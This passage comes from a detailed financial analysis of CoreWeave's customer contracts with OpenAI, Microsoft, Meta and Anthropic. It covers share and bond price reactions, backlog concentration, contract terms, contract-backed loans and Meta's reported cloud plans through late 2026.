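Bond prices are a cleaner test of whether the Anthropic deal made CoreWeave look safer. Buyers of the ordinary notes agreed their terms after the Meta announcement and before the Anthropic one. The notes then rose to 101.88 cents on the dollar in early trading, according to Rallies' *CoreWeave Lands Multibillion Anthropic AI Deal, Issues $1.75B Bonds and $3.5B Notes*. On April 16, CoreWeave sold another $1 billion of them at 102% of face value (CoreWeave, 2026). At those prices, the notes yield about 9.3% a year if held to maturity, nearly half a percentage point less than at their original price.

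Lenders had thus become slightly more confident, although new bonds often rise a little after a sale, and CoreWeave had announced another large customer, Jane Street, by the April 16 sale. Cheaper borrowing on existing debt can explain little of the $5.3 billion gain. A rate cut of 0.45 points on all $24.9 billion of CoreWeave's debt at the end of March would save $112 million a year, worth about $0.4 billion over five years at the same discount rate.

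### Sector news and short sellers

News from the rest of the industry was favorable but does not seem strong enough to explain the rise. Moadel notes that the chip manufacturer TSMC had reported a 35% increase in quarterly revenue. Among the large cloud companies, Amazon rose 2.02% on April 10 and Microsoft fell 0.59%. But Anthropic was also reported that day to be considering designing its own chips, which could eventually reduce its need for the Nvidia hardware that CoreWeave rents out, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026).

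Short covering is another possible cause. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the price jumps instead, some buy at once to limit their losses, which pushes the price higher. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) had already described CoreWeave as a possible target for such a short squeeze, when about 8.44% of the shares available for trading had been sold short.

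Some short sellers may again have been buying shares to close old positions on April 10, but the trading data do not show whether they were, because they cover only new short sales, including routine ones by market makers. Equibles (2026) counted 21.7 million shares sold short that day, 52.9% of the trades it covers, up from 15.4 million on April 9 and 3.3 million on April 8. The increase on April 9 and 10 fits the convertible sale well, since buyers of the notes would have been hedging then.

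### What analysts made of it

Several analysts became more optimistic. Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWV Stock Surge More Than 8% Today?* reported that D.A. Davidson saw CoreWeave becoming the preferred neocloud of the leading AI labs. Roth Capital raised its price target from $110 to $135. Bank of America raised its target from $100 to $120 because the new contracts made growth easier to predict, according to the Miami Herald. Macquarie raised its target from $90 to $125 and began recommending the shares, according to Parameter.

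The higher targets are weaker evidence than they look, because an analyst who recommends a share generally has to raise the target once the price passes it or else drop the recommendation. Bank of America's old target was below the April 10 closing price, and Macquarie's was below the share price even before the Anthropic news.

Morningstar kept its fair value estimate at $97 after the Meta announcement. By that estimate, the shares were about 5% overvalued at the close on April 10. Moadel's main reasons for caution were that CoreWeave was spending far more cash than it took in and planned to invest $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026. A new customer does not remove that problem, because CoreWeave has to build the capacity first.

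The Motley Fool said investors liked the addition of another customer, and The Next Web called the deal CoreWeave's most visible attempt to depend less on any one hyperscaler. Both explanations are plausible, but neither outlet offered a way to tell whether investors were reacting to diversification or simply to more sales.

### Reactions to other contracts

Larger new contracts did not produce larger share price gains, which suggests that investors did not mainly care about contract size. The 2025 prices below are from Stock Analysis' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV)* (2025), and the changes in market value for that year are based on the number of shares outstanding at the end of December.

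| Date | Customer | Announced size ($ billion) | Share price change | Change in market value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2025 | OpenAI | up to 6.5 | −5.05% | −3.4 |
| September 30, 2025 | Meta | up to 14.2 | +11.70% | +7.2 |
| April 9, 2026 | Meta | 21 | +3.49% | +1.6 |
| April 10, 2026 | Anthropic | not disclosed | +10.87% | +5.3 |

OpenAI's first contract, worth up to $11.9 billion, came in March 2025, before CoreWeave's shares were trading. CoreWeave still cut the price range for its share sale, and Fortune reported that the shares ended their first day one cent above the $40 offer price. OpenAI added up to $4 billion in May, as *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reported on May 15. The share price move that day was too small for Ticker League's lists of the twenty largest gains and falls. The shares rose 22.09% the next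 day, but the delay makes it hard to attribute that gain to the contract.

The September order took OpenAI's total to about $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025). The shares were up 4.2% at one point that day but closed lower, and they fell another 4.99% the next day. Five days after the OpenAI announcement, the shares rose on Meta's order, by as much as 15.9% after the opening, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025). They peaked in the morning and closed below that peak, much as they did on April 10. The shares also gained 7.60% on September 15, 2025, the day of an agreement with Nvidia.

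The table fits the idea that investors value variety in CoreWeave's customers. The shares fell when OpenAI, already a very large customer, ordered more, and investors reacted more strongly to Meta's first big public order than to its larger second one. The shares also rose sharply after the deal with Anthropic, a new customer. However, Intrator said in September 2025 that Meta had come back after earlier contracts, so it was not new to CoreWeave. With only four announcements and shares this volatile, ordinary daily swings could also have produced the same pattern.

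### The rest of April

The shares rose another 8.1% on Monday, April 13, and 6.3% on Tuesday. They reached their highest close of the month, $122.54, on April 22. CoreWeave also raised $1.0 billion in April by privately selling 9 million new shares at $109 each, 7% above the April 10 close.

The shares fell 6.2% on April 24 and 5.8% on April 28. They still ended the month at $111.60, 9.4% above their April 10 close, and did not trade below $102 in April after that close. Investors did not quickly reverse their first reaction to the Anthropic deal, but the whole rise cannot be credited to it because later contracts and financing also affected the shares.

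The shares fell 11.4% on May 8 and closed at $99.81 on May 19, below their level on the day of the announcement. They recovered by June but stood at $54.62 on December 3, after the autumn sell-off, according to YCharts' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV)*.

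## Microsoft and the OpenAI contracts

When CoreWeave went public in March 2025, it reported in its prospectus that Microsoft had supplied 62% of its 2024 revenue. Microsoft and one other customer, which CoreWeave did not name, together made up 77%, and no other customer reached 10%.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Largest customer | Largest few together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | 16% | 41% (three customers) |
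| 2023 | 229 | 35% (Microsoft) | 73% (three customers) |
| 2024 | about 1,900 | 62% (Microsoft) | 77% (two customers) |

CoreWeave became more dependent on Microsoft even though its other business was growing quickly. Under a master services agreement signed in February 2023, its revenue from Microsoft rose about fifteenfold, from $81 million in 2023 to $1.2 billion in 2024. Revenue from other customers rose nearly fivefold, from $148 million to about $700 million.

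CoreWeave's future revenue depended on Microsoft even more heavily. On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Nitin Agrawal said that one customer had made up about 85% of the backlog at the start of that year. That customer was almost certainly Microsoft. CoreWeave had $15.1 billion of remaining performance obligations at the time, so 85% would be about $12.8 billion. This is consistent with Capital Brief's *Microsoft withdraws some CoreWeave agreements ahead of US$35b IPO*, which put Microsoft's five contracts at more than $10 billion by 2030.

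### OpenAI's work on Microsoft's account

Microsoft is an unusual customer for CoreWeave because its own cloud, Azure, competes with CoreWeave. According to Sacra's *Microsoft buys GPUs from CoreWeave*, Azure could not get GPUs fast enough to meet the demand OpenAI was generating. Microsoft therefore rented chips from its smaller rival to keep ChatGPT and its own OpenAI-based services running. Tech Monitor also linked the rented capacity to OpenAI's models.

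OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave some support to this account in a video for investors before the listing. He called CoreWeave "one of our earliest and largest compute partners", as quoted in Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025). OpenAI's own large contract with CoreWeave was only days old, so Altman probably meant mostly capacity that Microsoft had rented.

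Two of CoreWeave's customers, Microsoft and OpenAI, therefore had the same end user. CoreWeave said in its prospectus that Microsoft would account for less than half of its committed future revenue once it included the new OpenAI contract. That is correct, since adding $11.55 billion from OpenAI to the existing $15.1 billion gives $26.65 billion, and Microsoft's $12.8 billion is 48% of that. But if Microsoft and OpenAI are counted together, the contract made CoreWeave's committed revenue more concentrated, because their combined share would be about 91%, up from 85% for Microsoft alone.

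The 91% overstates CoreWeave's dependence on OpenAI, since Microsoft may have used some of the capacity for other work and would still owe its take-or-pay fees if OpenAI used less. The overlap matters more when Microsoft's orders expire, because Microsoft will have less reason to renew them if OpenAI has moved its work elsewhere. OpenAI began to do so in 2025, when its exclusive partnership with Microsoft ended and it shifted much of its training to Oracle and the data center developer Crusoe, according to The Decoder.

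### The option Microsoft declined

In early March 2025, just after CoreWeave filed for its listing, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from some of its agreements with CoreWeave because of delivery problems and missed deadlines, but had kept other contracts and remained an important partner. CoreWeave called the report false. A spokesperson said there had been "no contract cancellations or walking away from commitments", according to BusinessWorld's *AI firm CoreWeave denies contract cancellations with Microsoft*.

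Semafor published a different account on March 20. Its unnamed sources said that Microsoft had declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion of further capacity, and that OpenAI had taken the contract instead. Microsoft and CoreWeave declined to comment. The amount matches the $11.9 billion contract that OpenAI had just signed, which makes the story more credible.

Semafor's account is compatible with CoreWeave's denial because an option is not a commitment. The Financial Times' account is not. CoreWeave's backlog offers a rough test of the two:

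| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Remaining performance obligations, end of 2024 | 15.1 |
| Plus OpenAI's March and May 2025 contracts | 15.6 |
| Less revenue earned in the first half of 2025 | 2.2 |
| Expected backlog, June 2025 | 28.5 |
| Actual backlog, June 2025 | about 30 |

New orders, from Microsoft or other customers, must have exceeded any cancellations by about $1.5 billion. If Microsoft had cancelled several billion dollars of orders in those months, CoreWeave would have needed equally large new orders to offset them. This supports CoreWeave's version but doesn't prove it. Microsoft could also have withdrawn before the end of 2024, in which case the $15.1 billion would already exclude the lost orders.

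Microsoft had several possible reasons to pass up the option. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had stopped or delayed some data center construction and wanted more flexibility in future expansion. Semafor thought Microsoft was becoming more selective about when and where it spent, since it had recently repeated its plan to spend $80 billion on AI. Late delivery by CoreWeave could also have contributed. One of the Financial Times' sources said the problems had affected Microsoft's trust in the company, according to Tech Monitor.

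### The $11.9 billion contract

CoreWeave (2025) announced the OpenAI deal on March 10, calling it a "net new contract". OpenAI committed to pay up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030 if CoreWeave delivered the capacity and kept it available. In its prospectus, CoreWeave said either company could terminate the agreement for cause, but described no right for OpenAI to leave simply because it no longer wanted the capacity.

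By March 14, CoreWeave also had to set up a subsidiary to hold the equipment and take out the usual contract-backed loan, in a form reasonably satisfactory to OpenAI. OpenAI probably wanted to make it harder for CoreWeave's other creditors to claim the machines that would run OpenAI's models.

A second agreement with OpenAI, dated May 8, 2025, shows in more detail what payment terms the two companies accept, though it probably covers the next order rather than this one. The *Master Services Agreement* lets CoreWeave suspend service only for a few reasons, such as a court order, agreed maintenance or an event beyond its control. OpenAI generally owes nothing for the service it misses, and its payments resume only when the service does. The main exception is a suspension that results solely from OpenAI's own breach. CoreWeave therefore bears the cost of most interruptions, including some it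 did not cause. It also needs OpenAI's written consent to change the technical specifications.

### The shares CoreWeave gave to OpenAI

As part of the March contract, CoreWeave agreed to issue $350 million of its shares to OpenAI at the listing price of $40. That came to 8.75 million shares, or 1.9% of the 464.1 million outstanding after the listing. CoreWeave stated in the prospectus that it would receive no proceeds from the shares, although The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had invested $350 million in CoreWeave.

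The shares were in effect a discount of about 3% on the contract. CoreWeave seems to have treated them that way, since it counted $11.55 billion of future revenue from OpenAI, exactly $350 million less than the headline price. The discount would be worth more to OpenAI if the listing went well and CoreWeave's share price rose.

OpenAI agreed not to sell the shares for up to 180 days. If it kept all of them, they were worth $893 million at the close on April 10, 2026, and $478 million on December 3. Even at the higher price, the stake was worth less than half of what OpenAI would pay CoreWeave in a typical year of the contract. The stake is too small to give OpenAI much influence over CoreWeave, whose founders hold most of the voting power, or much reason to choose CoreWeave over a cheaper supplier.

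### What the contract was worth each year

The contract's yearly value depends on when the payments start. Spread evenly from March 2025 to October 2030, $11.9 billion comes to $2.1 billion a year. Fortune described it as a five-year contract, which would average $2.4 billion a year and suggests service was due to begin around October 2025. The payments probably started lower and rose as CoreWeave installed more chips.

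| CoreWeave's revenue | $ billion | OpenAI at $2.1 billion a year | OpenAI at $2.4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.9 | 112% | 125% |
| 2025 | about 5 | 43% | 48% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 13.0 to 13.3 | 16% | 18% |

The 2026 forecast is from trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026), an Austrian report on the September quarter.

OpenAI's contract was worth more in a typical year than CoreWeave's entire 2024 revenue, and it increased CoreWeave's committed future revenue by 77%. When OpenAI signed, CoreWeave was about to sell shares, and newspapers were reporting that Microsoft, its largest customer, was pulling back. The contract replaced the business that Microsoft had reportedly turned down and gave CoreWeave a second very large customer to show investors.

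Investors still had doubts after the contract. Semafor reported that CoreWeave was trying to raise up to $2.7 billion, but the company and a few existing shareholders sold 37.5 million shares for $1.5 billion, not counting any extra shares sold to the banks.

### The expansions to $22.4 billion

OpenAI ordered more capacity within two months of the listing. On an earnings call in May 2025, CoreWeave mentioned a $4 billion expansion by an AI company it did not name, and a filing the next day identified the customer as OpenAI. The commitment runs through April 2029 (Sophia, 2025, *Coreweave signs new $4 billion deal with OpenAI, filing shows*). In September, OpenAI added up to $6.5 billion. In a statement CoreWeave released, Peter Hoeschele, who runs infrastructure at OpenAI, praised CoreWeave's speed and called it an important partner.

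| Order | Maximum value ($ billion) | Runs through | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11.9 | October 2030 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| May 2025 | 4.0 | April 2029 | 1.0 |
| September 2025 | 6.5 | four to five years (assumed) | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Total | 22.4 | | 4.4 to 5.0 |

The assumed length of the September order is based on CoreWeave's other contracts, which averaged about four years at the end of 2024 and about five years for new capacity in 2026. If all three orders were running at full value, OpenAI would pay CoreWeave $1.1 billion to $1.25 billion a quarter. That is 30% to 34% of CoreWeave's revenue for July to September 2026.

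OpenAI probably hasn't firmly committed to the full $22.4 billion. Agrawal said in November 2025 that no customer made up more than about 35% of the $55.6 billion backlog, or $19.5 billion. After deducting the $350 million of shares, OpenAI's orders come to about $22.1 billion, which is $2.6 billion above that limit. OpenAI could hardly have paid the difference already, because CoreWeave's revenue from all customers in the first nine months of 2025 was only $3.6 billion. Some of the difference is probably rounding. The rest may be capacity that OpenAI could decline, or revenue that CoreWeave expected to lose through late delivery and service credits.

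By mid-2025, OpenAI probably accounted for more of CoreWeave's backlog than Microsoft did. OpenAI's first two orders totaled about $15.6 billion, roughly half of the backlog at the time, while Microsoft's $12.8 billion was shrinking as CoreWeave delivered on it. The change made CoreWeave less dependent on Microsoft but replaced some of the safest revenue in the industry with commitments from a lab that lacked comparable credit standing.

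### Microsoft after the listing

Microsoft seems to have signed another contract with CoreWeave despite the reported delivery problems. On the November 2025 call, Michael Intrator said a "leading hyperscaler" had signed its sixth contract with CoreWeave. The customer was probably Microsoft, because Intrator had just discussed Meta separately and Microsoft had held five contracts in March. He did not give the new contract's size.

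Intrator also said that the customer on the first of CoreWeave's contracts for more than 10,000 H100 chips had renewed two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original. He did not name the customer, so it may not have been Microsoft. The renewal does show that at least one large buyer was willing to pay nearly the original price for an Nvidia model from 2022.

Most of Microsoft's renewals are probably still to come. Its agreement with CoreWeave dates from 2023, and the contracts it had as of early 2025 ran until as late as 2030. A contract of average length, four years, signed in 2023 would end in 2027.

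Microsoft also rents from CoreWeave's competitors. In April 2026, it agreed to take 30,000 more Nvidia chips from Nscale at a site in Norway where it had already committed $6.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had held talks about capacity at the same site but did not reach an agreement.

Crusoe is building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Abilene, Texas. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had dropped plans to expand there further and that Microsoft was adding two buildings. A year earlier, OpenAI had reportedly taken the CoreWeave capacity that Microsoft declined.

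These deals are encouraging for data center owners, because one of the two customers was ready to buy when the other was not. They are less encouraging for CoreWeave, because Microsoft clearly still wanted to rent capacity in 2026 but could get it elsewhere.

### Deliveries by late 2026

CoreWeave is probably delivering at least part of OpenAI's capacity. By August 2026, it had begun work on contracts making up more than half of its backlog, and OpenAI's orders were about a year old or more. According to trend, CoreWeave's revenue for the September quarter beat analysts' average forecast of $3.55 billion, and the company raised the bottom of its forecast for the year from $12.4 billion to $13.0 billion. A sharp cut by either OpenAI or Microsoft would have made those results difficult to achieve, although growth from other customers could have offset a smaller one.

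OpenAI's three orders have become a smaller part of CoreWeave's future business. They would make up 17% of the $132.5 billion backlog at the end of September 2026 if OpenAI had paid nothing so far, and less if it had paid anything. OpenAI's total share could be higher if it placed any of the large orders that CoreWeave announced during 2026 without naming the customer.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

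OpenAI's CoreWeave bill of $4.4 billion to $5.0 billion a year is not especially large for a leading AI lab. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the June 2026 quarter alone. The greater risk is that OpenAI has promised its many suppliers more than it can pay.

OpenAI's other projects include Stargate, a data center program whose first campus was designed for 1.2 gigawatts, compared with the 1.5 gigawatts CoreWeave was using for all of its customers in June 2026. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said in March that the company was developing more than half a dozen other US sites, including one in Wisconsin with Oracle.

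The decisions in Texas and Norway are weak evidence that OpenAI was short of money. Katti said OpenAI had put the extra Texas capacity in other locations. In both cases OpenAI turned down additional capacity and, as far as the reports show, did not break a commitment. If money became tight, OpenAI would probably give up planned sites before it stopped paying for chips that were already serving its users. That gives CoreWeave some protection on the capacity it has delivered, but less on capacity it has yet to build.

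During 2025, lenders became more comfortable with customers that lacked an investment-grade rating. In the September quarter, CoreWeave arranged a new loan at 4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate. Agrawal said this was 9 points less than CoreWeave had paid on the part of an earlier loan that relied on such customers. The comparison suggests that the new loan also relied on customers in this group, which probably includes OpenAI. CoreWeave's own progress is unlikely to explain all of a fall that large.

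Customers have also started to pay more in advance. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, described customers as an increasingly important source of finance for CoreWeave and reported that the company expected $9 billion of prepayments. These reduce CoreWeave's potential losses from an OpenAI default if OpenAI is among the customers paying early, but do little to reduce that risk if the money comes mainly from Meta or Microsoft.

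### Optimists and skeptics

Gerut (2025) reported in *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* that optimists expected revenue from signed contracts to far exceed CoreWeave's debts in time. OpenAI's three orders within about six months in 2025 support this view. By November 2025, nine of CoreWeave's ten largest customers had signed more than one agreement, and the tenth was new.

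Skeptics in the same article worried that CoreWeave's spending commitments were too large for its revenue and cash flow. At the time, it had $9.7 billion of bills due within a year. The optimists could also be right, because CoreWeave could have good contracts and still run short of cash if a large customer paid late or a data center opened late.

A second criticism, which Semafor made in March 2025, is that OpenAI was paying CoreWeave with money that largely came from Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer. Semafor called the AI economy a "closed loop" that would last until ordinary businesses spent much more on AI. If that was right, Microsoft and OpenAI were not independent sources of revenue, because both could have suffered if Microsoft spent less. Counting customers can therefore make CoreWeave look safer than it is, although the argument is weaker for contracts that OpenAI can pay for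 out of its own sales.

Semafor also cited the investor Jeffrey Emanuel, who compared CoreWeave to WeWork, which rented office buildings on long leases and let them out for short periods. When tenants left during the pandemic, WeWork still owed the rent. The comparison is partly unfair because OpenAI and Microsoft have signed multi-year contracts and cannot simply leave. It becomes more accurate as those contracts near their end, since some of CoreWeave's own leases run much longer.

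The damage from an OpenAI default would depend mostly on the market for chips at the time. If CoreWeave rented all of OpenAI's capacity to others at a 30% lower price, it would lose $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or 10% to 11% of its expected 2026 revenue. If the chips stayed idle, it would lose the full $4.4 billion to $5.0 billion a year. That is more than its net interest expense, which was $846 million in the September 2026 quarter according to EconoTimes, or about $3.4 billion a year. Even in a shortage like that of mid-2026, prices could fall by much more than 30% if OpenAI failed, because OpenAI's other suppliers would also be trying to rent out their capacity.

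## Meta's contracts

Meta is a safer debtor than OpenAI because it can pay CoreWeave out of a large and established advertising business. Meta's two announced orders come to about $35 billion, compared with $22.4 billion for OpenAI's three. But Meta builds data centers on a far larger scale than CoreWeave. In July 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell almost 14% in a day after a report that Meta planned to sell computing power itself.

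### The two orders

Both orders fall under a master services agreement the companies signed in December 2023. In the first, announced on September 30, 2025, Meta committed to pay up to about $14.2 billion through 2031 and received an option to expand. The order gives Meta access to Nvidia's GB300 systems, which Michael Intrator told Bloomberg Law were the chipmaker's latest.

Meta signed the second order on March 31, 2026, and CoreWeave announced it on April 9. According to CoreWeave's filing that day, the price of about $21 billion covers new capacity through December 20, 2032, and extra capacity through April 10, 2032. Meta obtained the extra capacity by exercising an option in an earlier order, presumably the September one.

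CoreWeave (2026) said that Meta would use the capacity for inference, which means running trained models. CoreWeave will spread the work over several sites and include some of the first installations of Vera Rubin, a newer Nvidia platform. Service under the new order starts in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). CoreWeave has since announced that it has a Vera Rubin system running and fully tested, but that doesn't show it will have thousands ready for Meta on time.

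| | September 2025 order | April 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Announced value | up to $14.2 billion | about $21 billion |
| Runs through | 2031 | April 2032 (option) and December 2032 (new capacity) |
| Nvidia systems | GB300 | Vera Rubin, among others |
| Average per year | $2.3 to $2.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |

The averages assume equal spending each year. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Secures $21 Billion Meta Contract* put the second order slightly higher, at $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion a year. With both orders running in full, Meta would pay CoreWeave roughly $6 billion a year, compared with $4.4 billion to $5.0 billion from OpenAI.

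CoreWeave does not appear to have announced a later order from Meta, but Meta could be one of the unnamed customers behind the more than $25 billion of commitments CoreWeave added early in the September 2026 quarter.

### How firmly Meta is committed

The master agreement between Meta and CoreWeave does not let either side terminate without cause. Either can terminate if the other becomes insolvent, or commits a serious breach and fails to fix it in time. If CoreWeave terminates because Meta has stopped paying, Meta owes all the remaining fees on every order, less whatever CoreWeave earns by renting or selling the machines to someone else. For example, if Meta defaulted with $10 billion still to pay and CoreWeave earned $6 billion from the machines elsewhere, Meta would owe $4 billion.

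Meta can end its contracts mainly if CoreWeave fails to deliver. If an event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a flood or a regional power shortage, interrupts service for long enough, Meta can stop paying. If the interruption continues, Meta can terminate and recover its prepaid fees. CoreWeave removed the exact time limits from the published text. Meta may also terminate if one of Meta's direct competitors buys CoreWeave, a right that could deter some of the most likely buyers.

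The individual orders override the master agreement, and CoreWeave has not published them, so they may contain exceptions to it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *CoreWeave* that the company moved $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments out of deferred revenue in the September 2026 quarter "as contracts became cancellable". Nothing public links that money to Meta.

### Borrowing against Meta's credit

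Meta's strong credit makes its contracts unusually good security for a loan. *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%* (Faisal, 2026) describes Meta's credit as AA, far above the investment-grade threshold. CoreWeave's own rating is below that threshold. The master agreement allows for this kind of borrowing. Meta cannot reasonably refuse to let CoreWeave transfer an order to a subsidiary to finance it, provided the subsidiary passes Meta's supplier checks.

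In March 2026, CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan that it called the first investment-grade financing secured on AI computing equipment and a customer contract. Moody's rated the non-recourse loan A3. Part of it has a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate, and part has a fixed rate of about 5.9%. CoreWeave can borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment is running steadily.

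CoreWeave did not name the customer, but Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion backed the loan. That is about $5 billion more than the September order. Older Meta orders may make up the difference, or the lenders may have counted the option that Meta exercised on March 31, the day after they signed the loan. The dates fit the second explanation well, since the loan matures in March 2032 and the option capacity runs until April 2032. If the lenders did count the option, it would be worth roughly $5 billion of the $21 billion, and the new capacity about $16 billion.

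CoreWeave raised a second loan against a Meta contract in December 2026, after its shares and bonds had fallen a long way. The loan was for $4.35 billion over six years at 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, and investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), a Chinese news report. CoreWeave will use the money to buy Nvidia chips for a data center in Dalton, Georgia. The April order, which runs to December 2032, is a better match for the loan than the $14.2 billion order Faisal ties it to, which ends in 2031, a year before the loan does.

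The table compares the two Meta loans with three others. The terms of the 2025 loan and the $3.1 billion loan come from CoreWeave's announcements, and the terms of the August loan come from TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

| Loan | Size ($ billion) | Points above the benchmark | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 2.6 | 4.00 | OpenAI, according to Cape Fear Advisors |
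| March 2026 | 8.5 | 2.25 | Meta |
| Later in spring or summer 2026 | 3.1 | 4.50 | not disclosed |
| August 2026 | 2.6 | 5.50 | not disclosed; contracts average three years |
| December 2026 | 4.35 | 3.00 | Meta |

All five loans are backed by chips and contracts, so much of the difference in price probably reflects who the customer is. If CoreWeave had paid 4.50 points instead of 2.25 on the full $8.5 billion, it would have owed $191 million more in interest each year. The August loan is a less fair comparison because its customers had signed shorter contracts.

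Meta's credit also lets CoreWeave borrow a larger share of what it spends. Cape Fear Advisors notes that CoreWeave told investors the December loan would cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. An older loan covers 90% of spending for one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% for another, reportedly OpenAI's. For every $1 billion of equipment, CoreWeave would therefore need $250 million from other sources for OpenAI but less than $100 million for Meta.

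Meta-backed loans held up well when investors lost confidence in CoreWeave. Unsecured notes that the company sold at 9.75% in April yielded 17.9% by November 25, an increase of more than 8 points. The margin on a Meta-backed loan rose only 0.75 points between March and December.

Lenders still charge CoreWeave more than they charge Meta. The December loan's initial terms implied a yield of at least 7.6%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). CoreWeave then negotiated a quarter of a point off the margin, which would bring the yield to around 7.4%. Meta's five-year notes, sold in November, pay 5.85%. Much of the roughly 1.5-point gap probably compensates lenders for the risk that CoreWeave delivers late or not at all.

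To protect against that risk, the March loan requires the subsidiary to stop passing cash to its parent if the parent goes bankrupt or if CoreWeave breaches the Meta contract badly enough for Meta to terminate it. This makes the loan safer but CoreWeave's unsecured bonds riskier, because the bondholders would lose access to some of the company's most reliable income when they needed it.

### The July 2026 report

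On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell spare AI capacity. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta was considering selling access to AI models running on its own machines, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service, or renting out the machines themselves, as CoreWeave does. The plans were at an early stage and could change. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute* gave the project's reported name as Meta Compute.

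CoreWeave's shares closed 13.9% lower and Meta's 8.8% higher, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026). CoreWeave's fall was larger in percentage terms than its gain on the day of the Anthropic announcement. Nebius, another neocloud, fell 17%, which suggests that investors were worried more about competition facing neoclouds in general than about CoreWeave's contracts with Meta.

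Meta declined to comment, but Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026) noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already raised the possibility with investors. CoreWeave does not appear to have responded publicly that day.

Meta's size gave investors reason to take the plan seriously. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that Meta had accumulated 20 gigawatts of capacity and would bring another 14 online within a few years. CoreWeave was using 1.5 gigawatts for all its customers at the time. If Meta rented out 5% of its 20 gigawatts, it would add 1 gigawatt to the market, or two thirds of CoreWeave's active capacity. However, not all of Meta's capacity is suitable for AI, and Meta needs most of it for its own services.

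Capacity's *Meta’s $48bn cloud question* (2026) said the plan could make Meta a lasting competitor to the neoclouds or could just be a way to sell a temporary surplus. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) took the news as a sign that too few people were using Meta's AI models. If so, the surplus might last, and Meta would have less reason to renew its contracts with CoreWeave.

The evidence so far favors a temporary surplus. Only three months earlier, Meta had committed $21 billion for inference capacity starting in 2027, which it would have been unlikely to do if it expected to have too much by then. It could well have spare machines in 2026 and a shortage later, because data centers open in large blocks while demand grows more smoothly. But Meta may have changed its forecast after signing, and it could not have cancelled the order for that reason.

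The plan had no obvious effect on CoreWeave's prices that summer, since CoreWeave raised them by 25% in the same month as the report. But Meta had probably not yet sold much capacity, so the increase reflects strong demand and doesn't show how CoreWeave would fare against Meta.

### When a customer becomes a competitor

Meta's move into the cloud business would not reduce what it owes CoreWeave. Under the master agreement, a customer's decision to compete is not grounds for termination, and the take-or-pay terms would still apply until the orders end. The lenders behind the December loan were evidently comfortable with Meta's plans, since they knew about them and still lent for six years at a rate much closer to Meta's than to CoreWeave's.

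Under the master agreement, Meta may use the service only for its own business operations and may not rent it out without CoreWeave's written approval. This should stop Meta from using CoreWeave's machines to undercut it, unless an unpublished order allows Meta to rent out the capacity.

Meta could easily work around the restriction, though, by moving its own work onto CoreWeave's chips and renting out the machines this frees in its own data centers. CoreWeave would have no say in this, and the effect on the market would be much the same. Meta might also argue that selling access to its models is part of its business operations, even when those models run on CoreWeave's chips.

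The competition would probably affect CoreWeave's short-term contracts first, since a company with a temporary surplus would not want to commit its machines for five years. CoreWeave charges more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short-term contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on four- and five-year contracts, according to the earnings call that Cape Fear Advisors cites. If extra supply from Meta and others lowered short-term prices to the long-term level, CoreWeave's revenue per megawatt on new short-term contracts would fall by roughly 40% to 50%.

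The larger risk comes when Meta's own orders end, in 2031 and 2032. By then CoreWeave should have repaid the two Meta loans, so it could accept much lower prices on the aging chips and still make money. But it will still owe rent on its buildings, since its leases typically run 12 to 15 years. If Meta left and CoreWeave could rent the same capacity to others for only half the price, its revenue would fall by about $3 billion a year. Meta could use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower price even if it wanted to stay.

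## Nvidia, financial firms and smaller customers

Besides the large AI labs and hyperscalers, CoreWeave sells to Nvidia, trading firms, smaller AI companies, ordinary businesses and government agencies. Few of these customers' contracts have a published value. The two largest published values are up to $6.3 billion for Nvidia's contract and $6 billion for Jane Street's, though Nvidia may never have to pay anything under its contract.

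### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

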